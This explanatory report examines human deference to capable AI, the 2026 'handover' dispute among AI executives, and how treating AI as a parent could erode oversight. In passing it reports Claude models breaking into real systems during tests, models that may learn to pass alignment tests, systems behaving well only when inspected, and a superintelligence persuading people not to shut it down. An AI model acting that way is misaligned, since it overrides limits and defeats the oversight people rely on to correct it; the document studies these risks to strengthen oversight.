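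We could as easily tell the opposite story, in which the man dismisses the danger because he had loving parents and has never stopped feeling safe. If psychologists can find a childhood explanation for hope, fear and dismissal alike, then finding one for a particular belief doesn't help us tell whether that belief is true. They would need evidence that the explanation fits the man, and even then they would have shown only that one of his reasons is bad.

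### A world without a protector

In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the idea that people dismiss danger because they feel protected. He recalls believing in God as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. He didn't expect God to bring him lemonade from the refrigerator, but he assumed that God would step in if things got bad enough, as loving parents would before a car hit their toddler. After he stopped believing in God, he still felt that everything would turn out all right, and in particular that human extinction was "not allowed".

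To get rid of this feeling, he imagined a universe that runs entirely on simple mathematical rules, like the Game of Life, in which each square on a grid turns on or off depending on its neighbours. Even God couldn't change what follows from the rules, any more than he could change the answer to a sum. If the rules imply that a tyrant tortures innocent people and dies happy, that is what happens, because no rule protects the innocent. Yudkowsky thinks we live in a universe like this, and says many atheists forget it when they treat democracy or technology as if they couldn't lead to a real catastrophe.

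Yudkowsky applied this debunking argument to himself and rightly concluded that people who can't imagine extinction happening aren't ready to discuss how likely it is. He didn't treat the fact that he once found extinction unthinkable as proof that it must happen.

He still hopes that people will one day be protected, in a future they have made safe enough that children can burn a finger but never get run over. He also expects that a superintelligence would find the universe much less threatening than we do. But people would have to build all this themselves, with nobody to save them if they got it wrong. He compares this to a child having to solve an adult's problem.

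In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". Deep atheists stop believing in God, as ordinary atheists do, but they also stop assuming that nature, tradition, teachers or their own parents will look after them, and they don't expect intelligence to make an AI good. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the wish to be looked after, which this outlook rejects. He writes that there is joy in trusting something that deserves it, and that refusing to be cared for can itself be childish.

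He thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. One is that reality offers no guarantees, so we should look at the evidence without assuming it will be comforting. The other is that particular people and institutions don't deserve much trust. The first is part of thinking clearly, but the second depends on the evidence, which could in principle show that one's parents are sensible and one's society is competent. Checking everything oneself also takes time and effort, so it makes sense only if one is likely to do better than the people one would otherwise trust.

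Distrust, like trust, can be a projection, as the correspondence hypothesis would predict for people whose parents let them down. Yudkowsky has written that he lost his basic trust in the sanity of the people around him when he rejected his parents' religion, and that until this happens "you don't start growing as a rationalist". Carlsmith doubts that this part of Yudkowsky's outlook comes from being rational, and points out that a person can also end up without parents by deciding that everyone else is a child by comparison.

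Even if Yudkowsky's distrust began in childhood, this wouldn't refute his views on AI. His argument that a very intelligent system could have almost any goals, including terrible ones, doesn't depend on his upbringing, and people could accept or reject it whatever their own childhoods were like.

Carlsmith also explains where a starting probability can come from by comparing the future to a shaken box of sand. If a good future is like a sandcastle, shaking the box will almost never produce one, so we should start out pessimistic. But if a future is good as long as nobody suffers, almost any arrangement of the sand will do. Two people who know equally little can therefore start with very different probabilities because they value different things, whatever their parents were like. Carlsmith adds that evidence can soon make the starting probability unimportant.

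In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) thinks people's basic trust or distrust of the universe comes from temperament, culture, habit and experiences such as the death of a child, and that reasoned belief is often the least important influence. His own view, "optimistic cosmism", is that the universe doesn't care about us but that we can, surprisingly, make parts of it friendly, through things like courts and scientific knowledge. He admits that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism. His view at least shows that people can stop believing in a cosmic parent without concluding that the universe is hostile.

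### Going back to the evidence

A psychological explanation is most useful to people who don't know why they believe something. A user who feels sure that future AI will be kind might realise that the feeling began during a month of comforting conversations with a chatbot. She should then set the feeling aside and see what other reasons she has. If she has none, she should return to the probability she would have given before those conversations. If she has read careful tests of how such systems behave when kindness puts them at a disadvantage, she can keep as much confidence as the tests justify.

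She can also ask whether she would accept equally good evidence for a conclusion she disliked and, following Freud, decide in advance what would change her mind. These checks would be worthwhile even if she had no interest in her childhood, but her childhood can suggest which beliefs to check first.

McBrayer points out that a belief's origin can never settle whether the belief is justified overall. If nine out of ten marbles in an urn are white, a marble from that urn is probably white, but someone who sees that hers is black should believe it is black. Similarly, an AI researcher might discover that his dread of superintelligence began the year his father died. He would have a good reason to reread the arguments, and he might find them just as convincing.

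## When is it reasonable to defer to a more capable system?

Nobody has time to check every belief against the evidence, and small children can check very few. A four-year-old who wants to know what a strange object is for has to ask someone, but she can choose whom to believe. Psychologists have found that her choice is related to her attachment to her mother as a baby.

### How children choose whom to believe

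In *Young children's trust in their mothers' claims* (2009), Corriveau, Harris and colleagues studied 147 children after assessing their attachment to their mothers at 15 months. Ninety-six were secure. Twenty-six were avoidant, meaning they explored alone and kept away from their mothers. Nine were resistant, meaning they stayed close to their mothers, watched them vigilantly and explored little. The other 16 were disorganized and might freeze or seem confused around their mothers.

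When the children were four, each sat across a table from their mother and a woman they had never met. An interviewer showed them odd household objects, such as a toilet flapper, and the two women gave a different made-up name or use for each object. The child had no way to tell who was right. About a year later, the children saw pictures that each blended two animals. Some were half cow and half horse, and each woman named one of the animals. Others were three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish, and the mother always gave the worse answer, "fish", while the stranger said "bird".

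The table shows the share of trials in which children chose to ask or to believe their mother.

| Attachment in infancy | Unfamiliar objects | Half-and-half pictures | Pictures that favoured the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoidant** | 58% | 47% | 34% |
| **Secure** | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| **Resistant** | 74% | 72% | 58% |
| **Disorganized** | 63% | 52% | 52% |

Secure children mostly relied on their mothers when they had no other evidence, and mostly agreed with the stranger when they could see that she was right. Avoidant children showed no reliable preference for their mothers, even when they had no evidence against what their mothers said. Resistant children never favored the stranger over their mothers, even when the mother called something a fish that looked much more like a bird.

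The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Corriveau and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how far they shifted when the picture contradicted the mother. Avoidant children responded to the evidence about as much as secure children did (24 points versus 23), but started with too little trust. The finding about resistant children is based on only nine children. The differences between groups remained after adjusting for vocabulary and social class, though something else about the children, such as temperament, might still explain them.

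Children's trust in an adult depends on both familiarity and results. In Corriveau and Harris (2009), *Choosing your informant*, 61 children aged three to five initially trusted a teacher they knew over one they didn't. Across the three studies in *Trust development as an expectancy-learning process*, children came to trust a helper more when the help worked more often, although their problems were only mildly distressing.

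Good deference responds to evidence. A securely attached child can believe her mother about the toilet flapper, where she can't judge the answer by looking, without believing her about the bird. An adult who consults a superintelligence would often be just as unable to judge its answers directly, and would need evidence about the superintelligence itself.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people who judge, after doing their honest best, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out themselves should let the authority's view replace their own reasons. She takes this idea, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the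 law's authority stops because the light is red, without weighing other reasons such as being in a hurry or wanting to avoid a fine.

Raz's argument for preemption is about error rates. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 230 times. The AI will be right in 190 of those disagreements and the user in 40. If she always follows the AI, she makes 50 mistakes. If she goes with her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she makes 125. Partial deference produces more mistakes than complete deference here, even though it feels more responsible.

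Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to pick green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that following an authority every time is worse than following it except when one is certain it is wrong. In the example above, suppose the user overrules the AI only in the 20 cases where she feels certain, and is right in 15 of them. She then makes 40 mistakes instead of 50. Overruling the AI helps whenever she is right more than half the times she does it. But she needs her own evidence to pick those occasions, and preemption rules out using it.

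Lackey's main objection is that preemption leaves people with no way to notice a bad authority. Suppose a pastor tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. She would find the claim outrageous because of everything else she knows about women and men, but if the pastor's word has replaced all of that, she has no grounds left for finding it outrageous. Lackey adds that cult members can sincerely judge that their leader is a better guide than they are, because the leader taught them how to judge.

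Zagzebski answers that if a doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient would trust her own judgment about the pills more than her belief that the doctor was competent, so the doctor would stop being an authority for her. Lackey thinks Zagzebski concedes the point here, since the patient has to compare the doctor's advice with what she already knows. The answer also covers only absurd mistakes. A patient would not notice a dose that was wrong by a third, and an adviser who wanted to mislead her would avoid advice that was obviously wrong.

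In a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey develops the worry about experts who exploit the people who trust them. The philosopher Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption that allows people to disagree with an authority in limited cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them vulnerable to such experts.

Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else, as jurors already do with expert witnesses. She thinks people can often recognise a good adviser even when they can't tell who is right, because they can tell who explains things clearly, listens and keeps an open mind. Judging advisers by these qualities is sensible with a hospital ethics consultant but risky with a chatbot, because developers can train a system to explain fluently and listen patiently whether or not its answers are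 true.

### Four conditions

Raz's argument assumes that the authority is trying to get the answer right. If an AI system were right 999 times in 1,000 and had aims of its own, the remaining answer might be the one that mattered most to it. Counting mistakes wouldn't reveal this. Deference to a more capable system is therefore reasonable only if it meets four conditions:

- It is competent in the domain in question, and not just impressive in others.
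- Its aims are aligned with those of the person deferring, so that it uses its ability on that person's behalf.
- It has a record that somebody independent can check against what actually happened.
- The person can withdraw, which means being able to stop relying on it at a bearable cost.

People can notice a bad authority by its record and respond by withdrawing. Small children can't do much of either for themselves, which is one reason teachers, doctors and courts check on parents.

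Deferring to a system on a medical diagnosis can meet all four conditions. Biopsies, scans and the course of the disease show which diagnoses were correct, so a hospital can count how often the system errs with similar patients. The patient can get a second opinion. The system's aims need some checking, because an insurer might prefer one that favors cheap treatments, but a record of its errors could expose that bias too.

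Even when an AI system is more capable than a doctor, the doctor shouldn't just pass on its answer. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. She hasn't seen the results or heard the reasons. The diagnosis is true and she knows it, but she can't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who reads out an AI system's diagnosis is in the same position. The diagnosis also doesn't settle whether the patient should spend his last months in treatment, which depends on what he cares about.

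Many users already ask chatbots for moral verdicts, which fail the third condition. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we have no independent check for moral expertise. There is no test, comparable to a biopsy in medicine, that shows who was in the wrong in a quarrel between sisters. The chatbot has also usually heard only one side.

There is still a case for moral deference. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that someone who suspects her own judgment is biased may make things worse by thinking further, because she will talk herself into what she already wanted to do. A person in the middle of a quarrel is often biased in this way. But she needs an adviser who is less biased than she is, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users won't be. It can still help with what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls secondary questions, such as what the main arguments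 are and how people have answered them. She can check those answers before making up her own mind.

Government is the hardest case for deference. No AI system has a record of governing a country, and skill at mathematics or medicine is weak evidence of skill at settling disputes between people who want incompatible things. The greatest difficulty is that citizens might be unable to withdraw their deference, whereas a patient who loses confidence in a diagnostic system can go to another hospital. Voters can remove a bad government because it doesn't fully control the courts, the army and the counting of votes, but a superintelligence that governed might control all of them.

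### The handover dispute

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand power to AI. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and "some" could mean a handful or a majority. She also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

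Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

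Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy and said faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei distinguished governing from carrying out tasks. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He also thought AI's freedom to build the next generation of AI might need limits. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rival executives of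 repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", so the two men disagree less than the headlines suggest. The harder problem is that AI could end up governing through a series of separate tasks. Suppose a city lets AI decide who gets housing, then which children social workers should visit, then where the police should patrol. The city could come to be governed by AI without anyone ever voting for it. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, and Mills notes that Amodei's own 2024 essay imagined an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people.

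The first argument for handing power to AI is that it could save lives. If self-driving cars killed a tenth as many people as human drivers, insisting on human drivers would result in ten times as many deaths. Mills reports that supporters extend this reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They can add that the alternative to rule by AI is rule by people, who start wars, take bribes and ignore problems that will arrive after the next election. A system that was demonstrably wiser and kinder might treat citizens better than any government has. And if Hinton is right that people can't control a much smarter system, handing over power on good terms, to something like his caring AI mother, would be better than losing it.

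Much of this supports giving AI systems tasks, but not power. An AI system can design a cancer drug while people decide whether to approve it and who pays for it. The argument from driving also depends on a long record of journeys and crashes that anyone can count, and government has no comparable record.

The case against handing control to a more capable system rests partly on human dignity and agency, which Fei-Fei Li defended against Hinton. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. The stronger reason is that a mistake might be permanent.

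Around 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, but only by governing the world. Suppose also that one more year of testing would lower the chance of the superintelligence killing everyone by one percentage point. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, so waiting a year would save more lives on average than it lost. But if the testing taught nobody anything, waiting would lose lives without saving any.

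### Could anyone tell whether a system was safe to trust?

Testing makes a handover safer only if it can distinguish a system with good aims from one that merely behaves well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims that the developers didn't intend) that nobody had noticed. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had nonetheless raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

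METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

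Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed reassuring evidence that the company didn't write down. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR access much like an employee's.

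Giving METR better access doesn't let the public check its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word about that evidence. Deferring in this way may well be reasonable, since METR has relevant expertise and can disclose when a company has redacted something.

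In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth break-in, in transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. But using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour works only if Claude is already trustworthy enough to report it.

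During the tests, the models were connected to the internet by mistake after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames this kind of security failure, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task. An employee with those two faults would be a poor choice to run anything unsupervised, even if they were very capable.

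The difficulty extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training gave it better aims or taught it to pass the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even ability is becoming harder to assess.

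METR considered the July models safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to be catastrophic, and that reason is already getting weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the same models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's reason would not apply to a superintelligence at all. A superintelligence's ability would be the best argument for taking its advice, but it would also make the system much more dangerous if its aims were bad.

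## How could treating AI as a parent weaken oversight, and what would counter it?

Oversight means people's ability and willingness to check, correct, restrict or shut down an AI system, and METR's reviews are one form of it. A superintelligence might take away people's ability to do this, and seeing it as a parent would affect their willingness. People who thought of an AI system as a loving parent might stop checking its work, avoid hearing about its faults, object to changing it or switching it off, or reward it for making their decisions for them.

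All of this is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from research on governments, religion, coding tools and companion apps. None of that research concerns people overseeing a superintelligence, and very little of it measures whether anyone saw an AI system as a parent.

### Fewer checks

Small children eat what their parents give them without checking that it is safe, because they assume their parents mean well. They are usually right. An overseer who assumed that an AI system cared about people might likewise conclude that checking its work for harm was a waste of time.

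Suppose that inspecting one of the system's outputs uses 1 unit of resources and, if the output is harmful, has a 50% chance of catching it in time. Each harmful output that gets through causes a loss of 100 units. If the overseer believes that a share *p* of the outputs is harmful, she expects an inspection to save 0.5 × 100 × *p*, or 50*p* units, which is more than the inspection uses whenever *p* is above 2%.

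Suppose the true rate is 4%. If she inspects every output, she loses 1 per output on the inspection and an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 from the harms she misses, for a total of 3. If she inspects nothing, her average loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4 per output, so she should inspect. But if she believes the rate is 1%, she expects to lose 1.5 per output with inspections and 1 without them, so she stops inspecting.

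Stopping is sensible given what she believes, but the inspections were also how she would have found out that she was wrong. In 500 inspections, she would catch two or three harmful outputs on average if the rate were 1%, and ten if it were 4%. Once she stops, she catches none, and may even take this as a sign that the system is safe.

She is trapped only if the harms are hard to see. If every harmful output caused an obvious disaster, she would soon notice four in every hundred. The danger is greatest with harms that are delayed or easy to blame on something else, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year.

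In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar among people who use AI for everyday work. One of the 12 regular users they interviewed had examined an AI system's work at first but later relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that the automatic checks caught, or had a defect that they missed.

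People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In the interviews, one user became careful again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, but Dissanayake and colleagues couldn't tell whether such care lasts.

This supports the second half of the argument, that people who expect few mistakes check less carefully and miss the hidden ones. It doesn't support the first half, that believing an AI system cares leads people to expect few mistakes. The users relaxed because the system had done well so far, they were in a hurry, or little was at stake, and none of these reasons requires believing that the system cares.

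The closest evidence from religion has not replicated. Kupor and colleagues reported in 2015 that reminders of God made people take more risks, as we would expect if feeling protected made people careless. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, reports that Will Gervais and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments with more than a thousand people and found no such effect, even after pooling their results with the original ones. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection* lists two replication attempts, both of which failed. These failures also weaken the case that God serves believers as a secure base, because that case relied partly on the same experiments.

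An obvious countermeasure is to fix the number of inspections in advance, so it doesn't depend on how the overseer feels about the system. The table compares the expected cost per output of three policies.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Inspect everything | Inspect nothing | Inspect one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| **2%** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **4%** | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.90 |

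If the overseer is right that the rate is 1%, her average loss per output is only 0.05 higher when she inspects one output in ten than when she inspects none. If she is wrong, she will find out, because after 5,000 outputs she will have inspected 500 and caught about ten harmful ones instead of the two or three she expected. She can then go back to inspecting everything. She should pick the outputs at random, because a system that could predict which ones she would inspect might behave well only on those.

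The case for fixed schedules rests more on this arithmetic than on trials, and the arithmetic assumes that inspectors catch half of the faults they look for. If they caught only a tenth, inspecting everything at a true rate of 4% would cost 4.6 per output, which is worse than doing nothing. The programmers who missed hidden defects show that low detection is a real risk. A schedule should also specify what to look for, and managers could plant known faults among the outputs to measure how many the inspectors find.

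### Godlike attributes

In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) argues that people might stop questioning an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because it would seem divine. Its immense computing power, access to a vast store of information, and presence on every connected device would resemble the omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence that believers attribute to God. Uyar expects people to conclude that the system is infallible and accept its decisions without criticism. The result would be a "technocratic theocracy", in which people leave decisions to a machine they regard much like a god.

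In one of Uyar's scenarios, a superintelligence has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others, and nobody questions its ethics any more. It then announces that 100 named people must die the next day for the good of future generations. In another scenario, a system that has eradicated several diseases proposes sacrificing a small group of people to save millions from a pandemic. Uyar thinks some people would accept such decisions because of the system's past successes, while others would object.

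The argument is speculative, and Uyar has no data on how many people would react either way. It also makes believers sound more docile than they are. Research on divine struggles shows that many get angry with God or feel that he has treated them unfairly, so people might often question even a being they thought was all-powerful.

Uyar's best example of unquestioning acceptance is the pocket calculator. Nobody double-checks its answer when multiplying two five-digit numbers, even if it cost a dollar and has no brand name. People trust calculators because they have a very long record of being right, and anyone who doubts an answer can work it out on paper. Nobody worships them or turns to them for comfort. So people can accept a machine's answers without question and without seeing it as anything like a god, and this is often reasonable.

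Uyar is more persuasive on what happens after something goes wrong. Believers often accept that God punishes whole nations with disasters because they assume it must be for the greater good. An overseer who thought this way about an AI system could see its harms and still learn nothing from them, because she would assume that each one was part of a wise plan. In the inspection example, she would have corrected her mistake once the harms were visible, but she can't do that if she explains them away.

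### Automation bias

People also rely too much on machines they have no feelings about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A doctor makes an error of commission if she follows a program's wrong advice, and an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the program didn't flag it.

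Oversight can also weaken without attachment. According to the safety report, people may follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine's judgment is better than their own. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research suggesting that people pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 1983 argument, known as the "ironies of automation", that when a machine takes over people's routine work, they lose the experience they need to step in when it fails.

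Automation bias isn't universal either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is encouraging for oversight, because professional overseers have more knowledge and more at stake.

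An overseer might approve a bad output because she is attached to the system or just complacent. We can't tell which by counting missed errors, since the behavior is the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions that researchers could test.

The simplest test would give people two equally accurate systems, one warm and one neutral. People would check both equally often if automation bias were the whole explanation, but would check the warm one less if they presumed that it cared about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) comes close to this test by studying how messages about language models affect people's reliance on the models' answers, but it reports only "nuanced effects". Even if people did check the warm system less, the reason might be that they took warmth as a sign of competence.

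Fear would make a better test because it activates attachment. Researchers could frighten some overseers with something unrelated to the task and give others an equally distracting puzzle. Both groups would have less attention to spare, so both should show more automation bias. If the frightened group sought out the system more and checked it less than the puzzle group did, that would be a sign of attachment.

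Researchers could also replace the system with a new one and show people that it is just as accurate. A complacent overseer should carry on as before, while an attached one should miss the old system and be slower to rely on the new one. Visible mistakes might also help tell them apart, because complacent people seem to become more careful after a mistake, at least for a while. An anxiously attached person might instead make excuses for the system, much as the resistant children in Corriveau's study stuck with their mothers' worse answers.

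Overseers who rely on an AI out of complacency need different remedies from those who rely on it for comfort. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Telling a complacent overseer that the system is wrong 4% of the time should help, but it would probably do less for someone who relies on the system for comfort.

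### Avoiding bad news

Someone who depends on a system may prefer not to know what is wrong with it. Shepherd and Kay (2012) studied this tendency in attitudes to government in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*. They argued that people who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Because doubting something one depends on is unpleasant, they come to trust the government more, and then avoid information that might damage this trust.

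They reported five studies. Unless the table says otherwise, people answered on scales from 1 to 9.

| Participants | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **48 students in Canada** | A simple or technical account of two experimental energy sources | Trust in the government to manage them was 5.4 after the simple account and 6.3 after the technical one |
| **46 students in Canada** | A simple or technical account of a biofuel | Dependence on the government was 4.3 after the simple account and 5.1 after the technical one, and trust was 4.5 and 5.4 |
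| **163 Americans** | Whether they read that the country had 40 or 240 years of oil left | People who found the subject complex were keener to avoid bad news about it, but only if they had read that 40 years were left |
| **197 Americans** | A simple or technical account of the economy | Among those whom the recession affected most, the technical account reduced interest in negative and vague headlines but not in positive ones |
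| **58 Canadians** | A simple or technical account of the economy | Dependence was 3.6 after the simple account and 4.8 after the technical one, trust was 3.7 and 4.9, and the wish to avoid economic news was 2.4 and 3.1 out of 7 |

The studies of oil and headlines are the most worrying for oversight. In them, the people most affected by an urgent problem, who had the most reason to pay attention, lost some interest in bad news about it when it seemed too complex to understand. By contrast, people whom the recession had hardly touched were more interested in the negative headlines after reading the technical account.

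Few people understand how a language model works, and many now depend on one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* describes a review, co-written by Kay, of four conditions that lead people to defend a system: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and little personal control. A superintelligence that ran much of the economy could meet all four. People who can't leave an AI system may also stop wanting to criticise it, which would be another reason to make sure they can leave.

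But the comparison with a parent fits these results only partly. In the biofuel study, participants rated how well pictures represented the relationship between government and public. The technical account made pictures of dependence seem more fitting but had no effect on ratings of pictures showing care and affection. Dependence alone could therefore be enough to make people want to avoid bad news, though a parental bond with AI might strengthen that wish.

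The results are also open to doubt because the first two studies were small and several of their p-values fell between .03 and .05. Even if the true effects were as large as those reported, studies of this size would have about an even chance of detecting them. The study of 58 Canadians tested the whole chain from ignorance to avoidance, but it measured every link in a single sitting, so it can't show that dependence caused the trust or that trust caused the avoidance.

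A follow-up by the same two psychologists, *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (Shepherd and Kay, 2014), reported that people who saw the government as competent were less inclined to learn about the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill. This fits their theory but isn't independent evidence for it. Their theory also builds on compensatory control theory, whose best-known experiment Hoogeveen and colleagues failed to replicate.

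In a larger study, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues tested the related claim that people rely more on their trust in the authorities when they know little about a risk. They asked 1,070 people about 33 risks, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. People who trusted the authorities thought the risks were smaller, but this link was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew more, the opposite of what an influential study of 90 students had found. In an unplanned analysis, the link was also slightly stronger among people who felt they had too little control, so feeling powerless may matter more than feeling ignorant. Pauer and colleagues didn't measure whether people avoided bad news, so Shepherd and Kay's main claim could still be right.

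The closest evidence about AI is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, and their score for negative attitudes toward it fell from 3.45 to 3.17, as we would expect if people stop criticising what they depend on. But their positive attitudes also fell, when they should have risen if people were defending AI. The participants may just have got used to it. We still need evidence on whether people who depend on an AI system avoid reports of its failures.

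One countermeasure is to explain AI in plainer language. In the recession study, among people who read the simple account, those affected by the recession were more interested in bad news. This is only weak evidence that plain language helps, but clear explanations take little effort and are worth having anyway. They will be harder to provide for a superintelligence, whose reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to explain simply and accurately.

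Independent evaluators are a stronger countermeasure, because their job is to look for bad news whether or not the public wants to hear it. Anthropic's staff came across the fourth break-in while preparing for a review by METR, which offers some support, but we can't infer from one case how often evaluators catch what companies miss. Evaluators may also come to depend on the companies for access, and on AI systems to do their work. If Shepherd and Kay are right, the people who rely most on a system will also be among the least willing to read a critical report about it. Evaluators therefore need to report not only to the public but also to somebody with the power to act, such as a regulator.

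### Keeping a system running

Overseers also have to be able to change a system or switch it off, and people who love it or feel sorry for it may object. Replika and ChatGPT users grieved and protested when their chatbots changed, and Replika's owner restored the old version for some of its users. In a random sample of 500 posts from five online forums about relationships with AI, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 10% were about a companion changing or ending.

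Some of these changes were safety measures. After a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI for months died by suicide, the company banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. Several users described the ban as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues think the ban was much needed but added to the distress it was meant to prevent. They also observe that users tend to distinguish the companion from the infrastructure it runs on. Someone who does this could easily see a safety update as something the company has done to her friend.

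People may resist a shutdown out of fear of loss or out of pity. A user who fears losing a companion wants to keep it for her own sake and might accept a good enough replacement. A user who pities the system is in the position of a parent, like those who called themselves Claude's "Keeper", and might want to save it even if she never spoke to it again. Storing a copy of the old model could reassure the user who pities it, but would be little comfort to one who missed talking to it. Pity may be justified if the system can suffer, but such a system can also be dangerous, so pity isn't enough to decide whether to leave it running.

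Users complaining about a companion app are very different from an operator refusing to shut down a dangerous system. The users on these forums had no power to keep anything running, and the people who have that power are mostly employees who may feel nothing for the product. Replika's owner also had an ordinary commercial reason to please its customers. Still, millions of attached users could make a shutdown expensive for a company or unpopular for a government. Hinton expects a superintelligence to be able to talk people out of switching it off, which would presumably be easier if they already loved it or felt sorry for it.

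Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest planning an AI companion's end in advance. One of their designs is a companion that looks like a cloud instead of a person and has a limited lifespan, which the user knows from the start. Other designs clearly mark role play as fiction, or help the user practise skills for human relationships before the companion ends. The researchers report that no major companion platform has tried anything like this.

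The main evidence for gradual retirement is that users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than those who had a change imposed on them. This is suggestive, but people who decide to leave may already be less attached, so giving others more time and control might not help them as much. The designs are prototypes for discussion, and we don't know whether they would reduce grief, let alone resistance to a shutdown. A badly designed farewell could make things worse, since a companion that seemed sad to be dying would make people pity it and want to save it.

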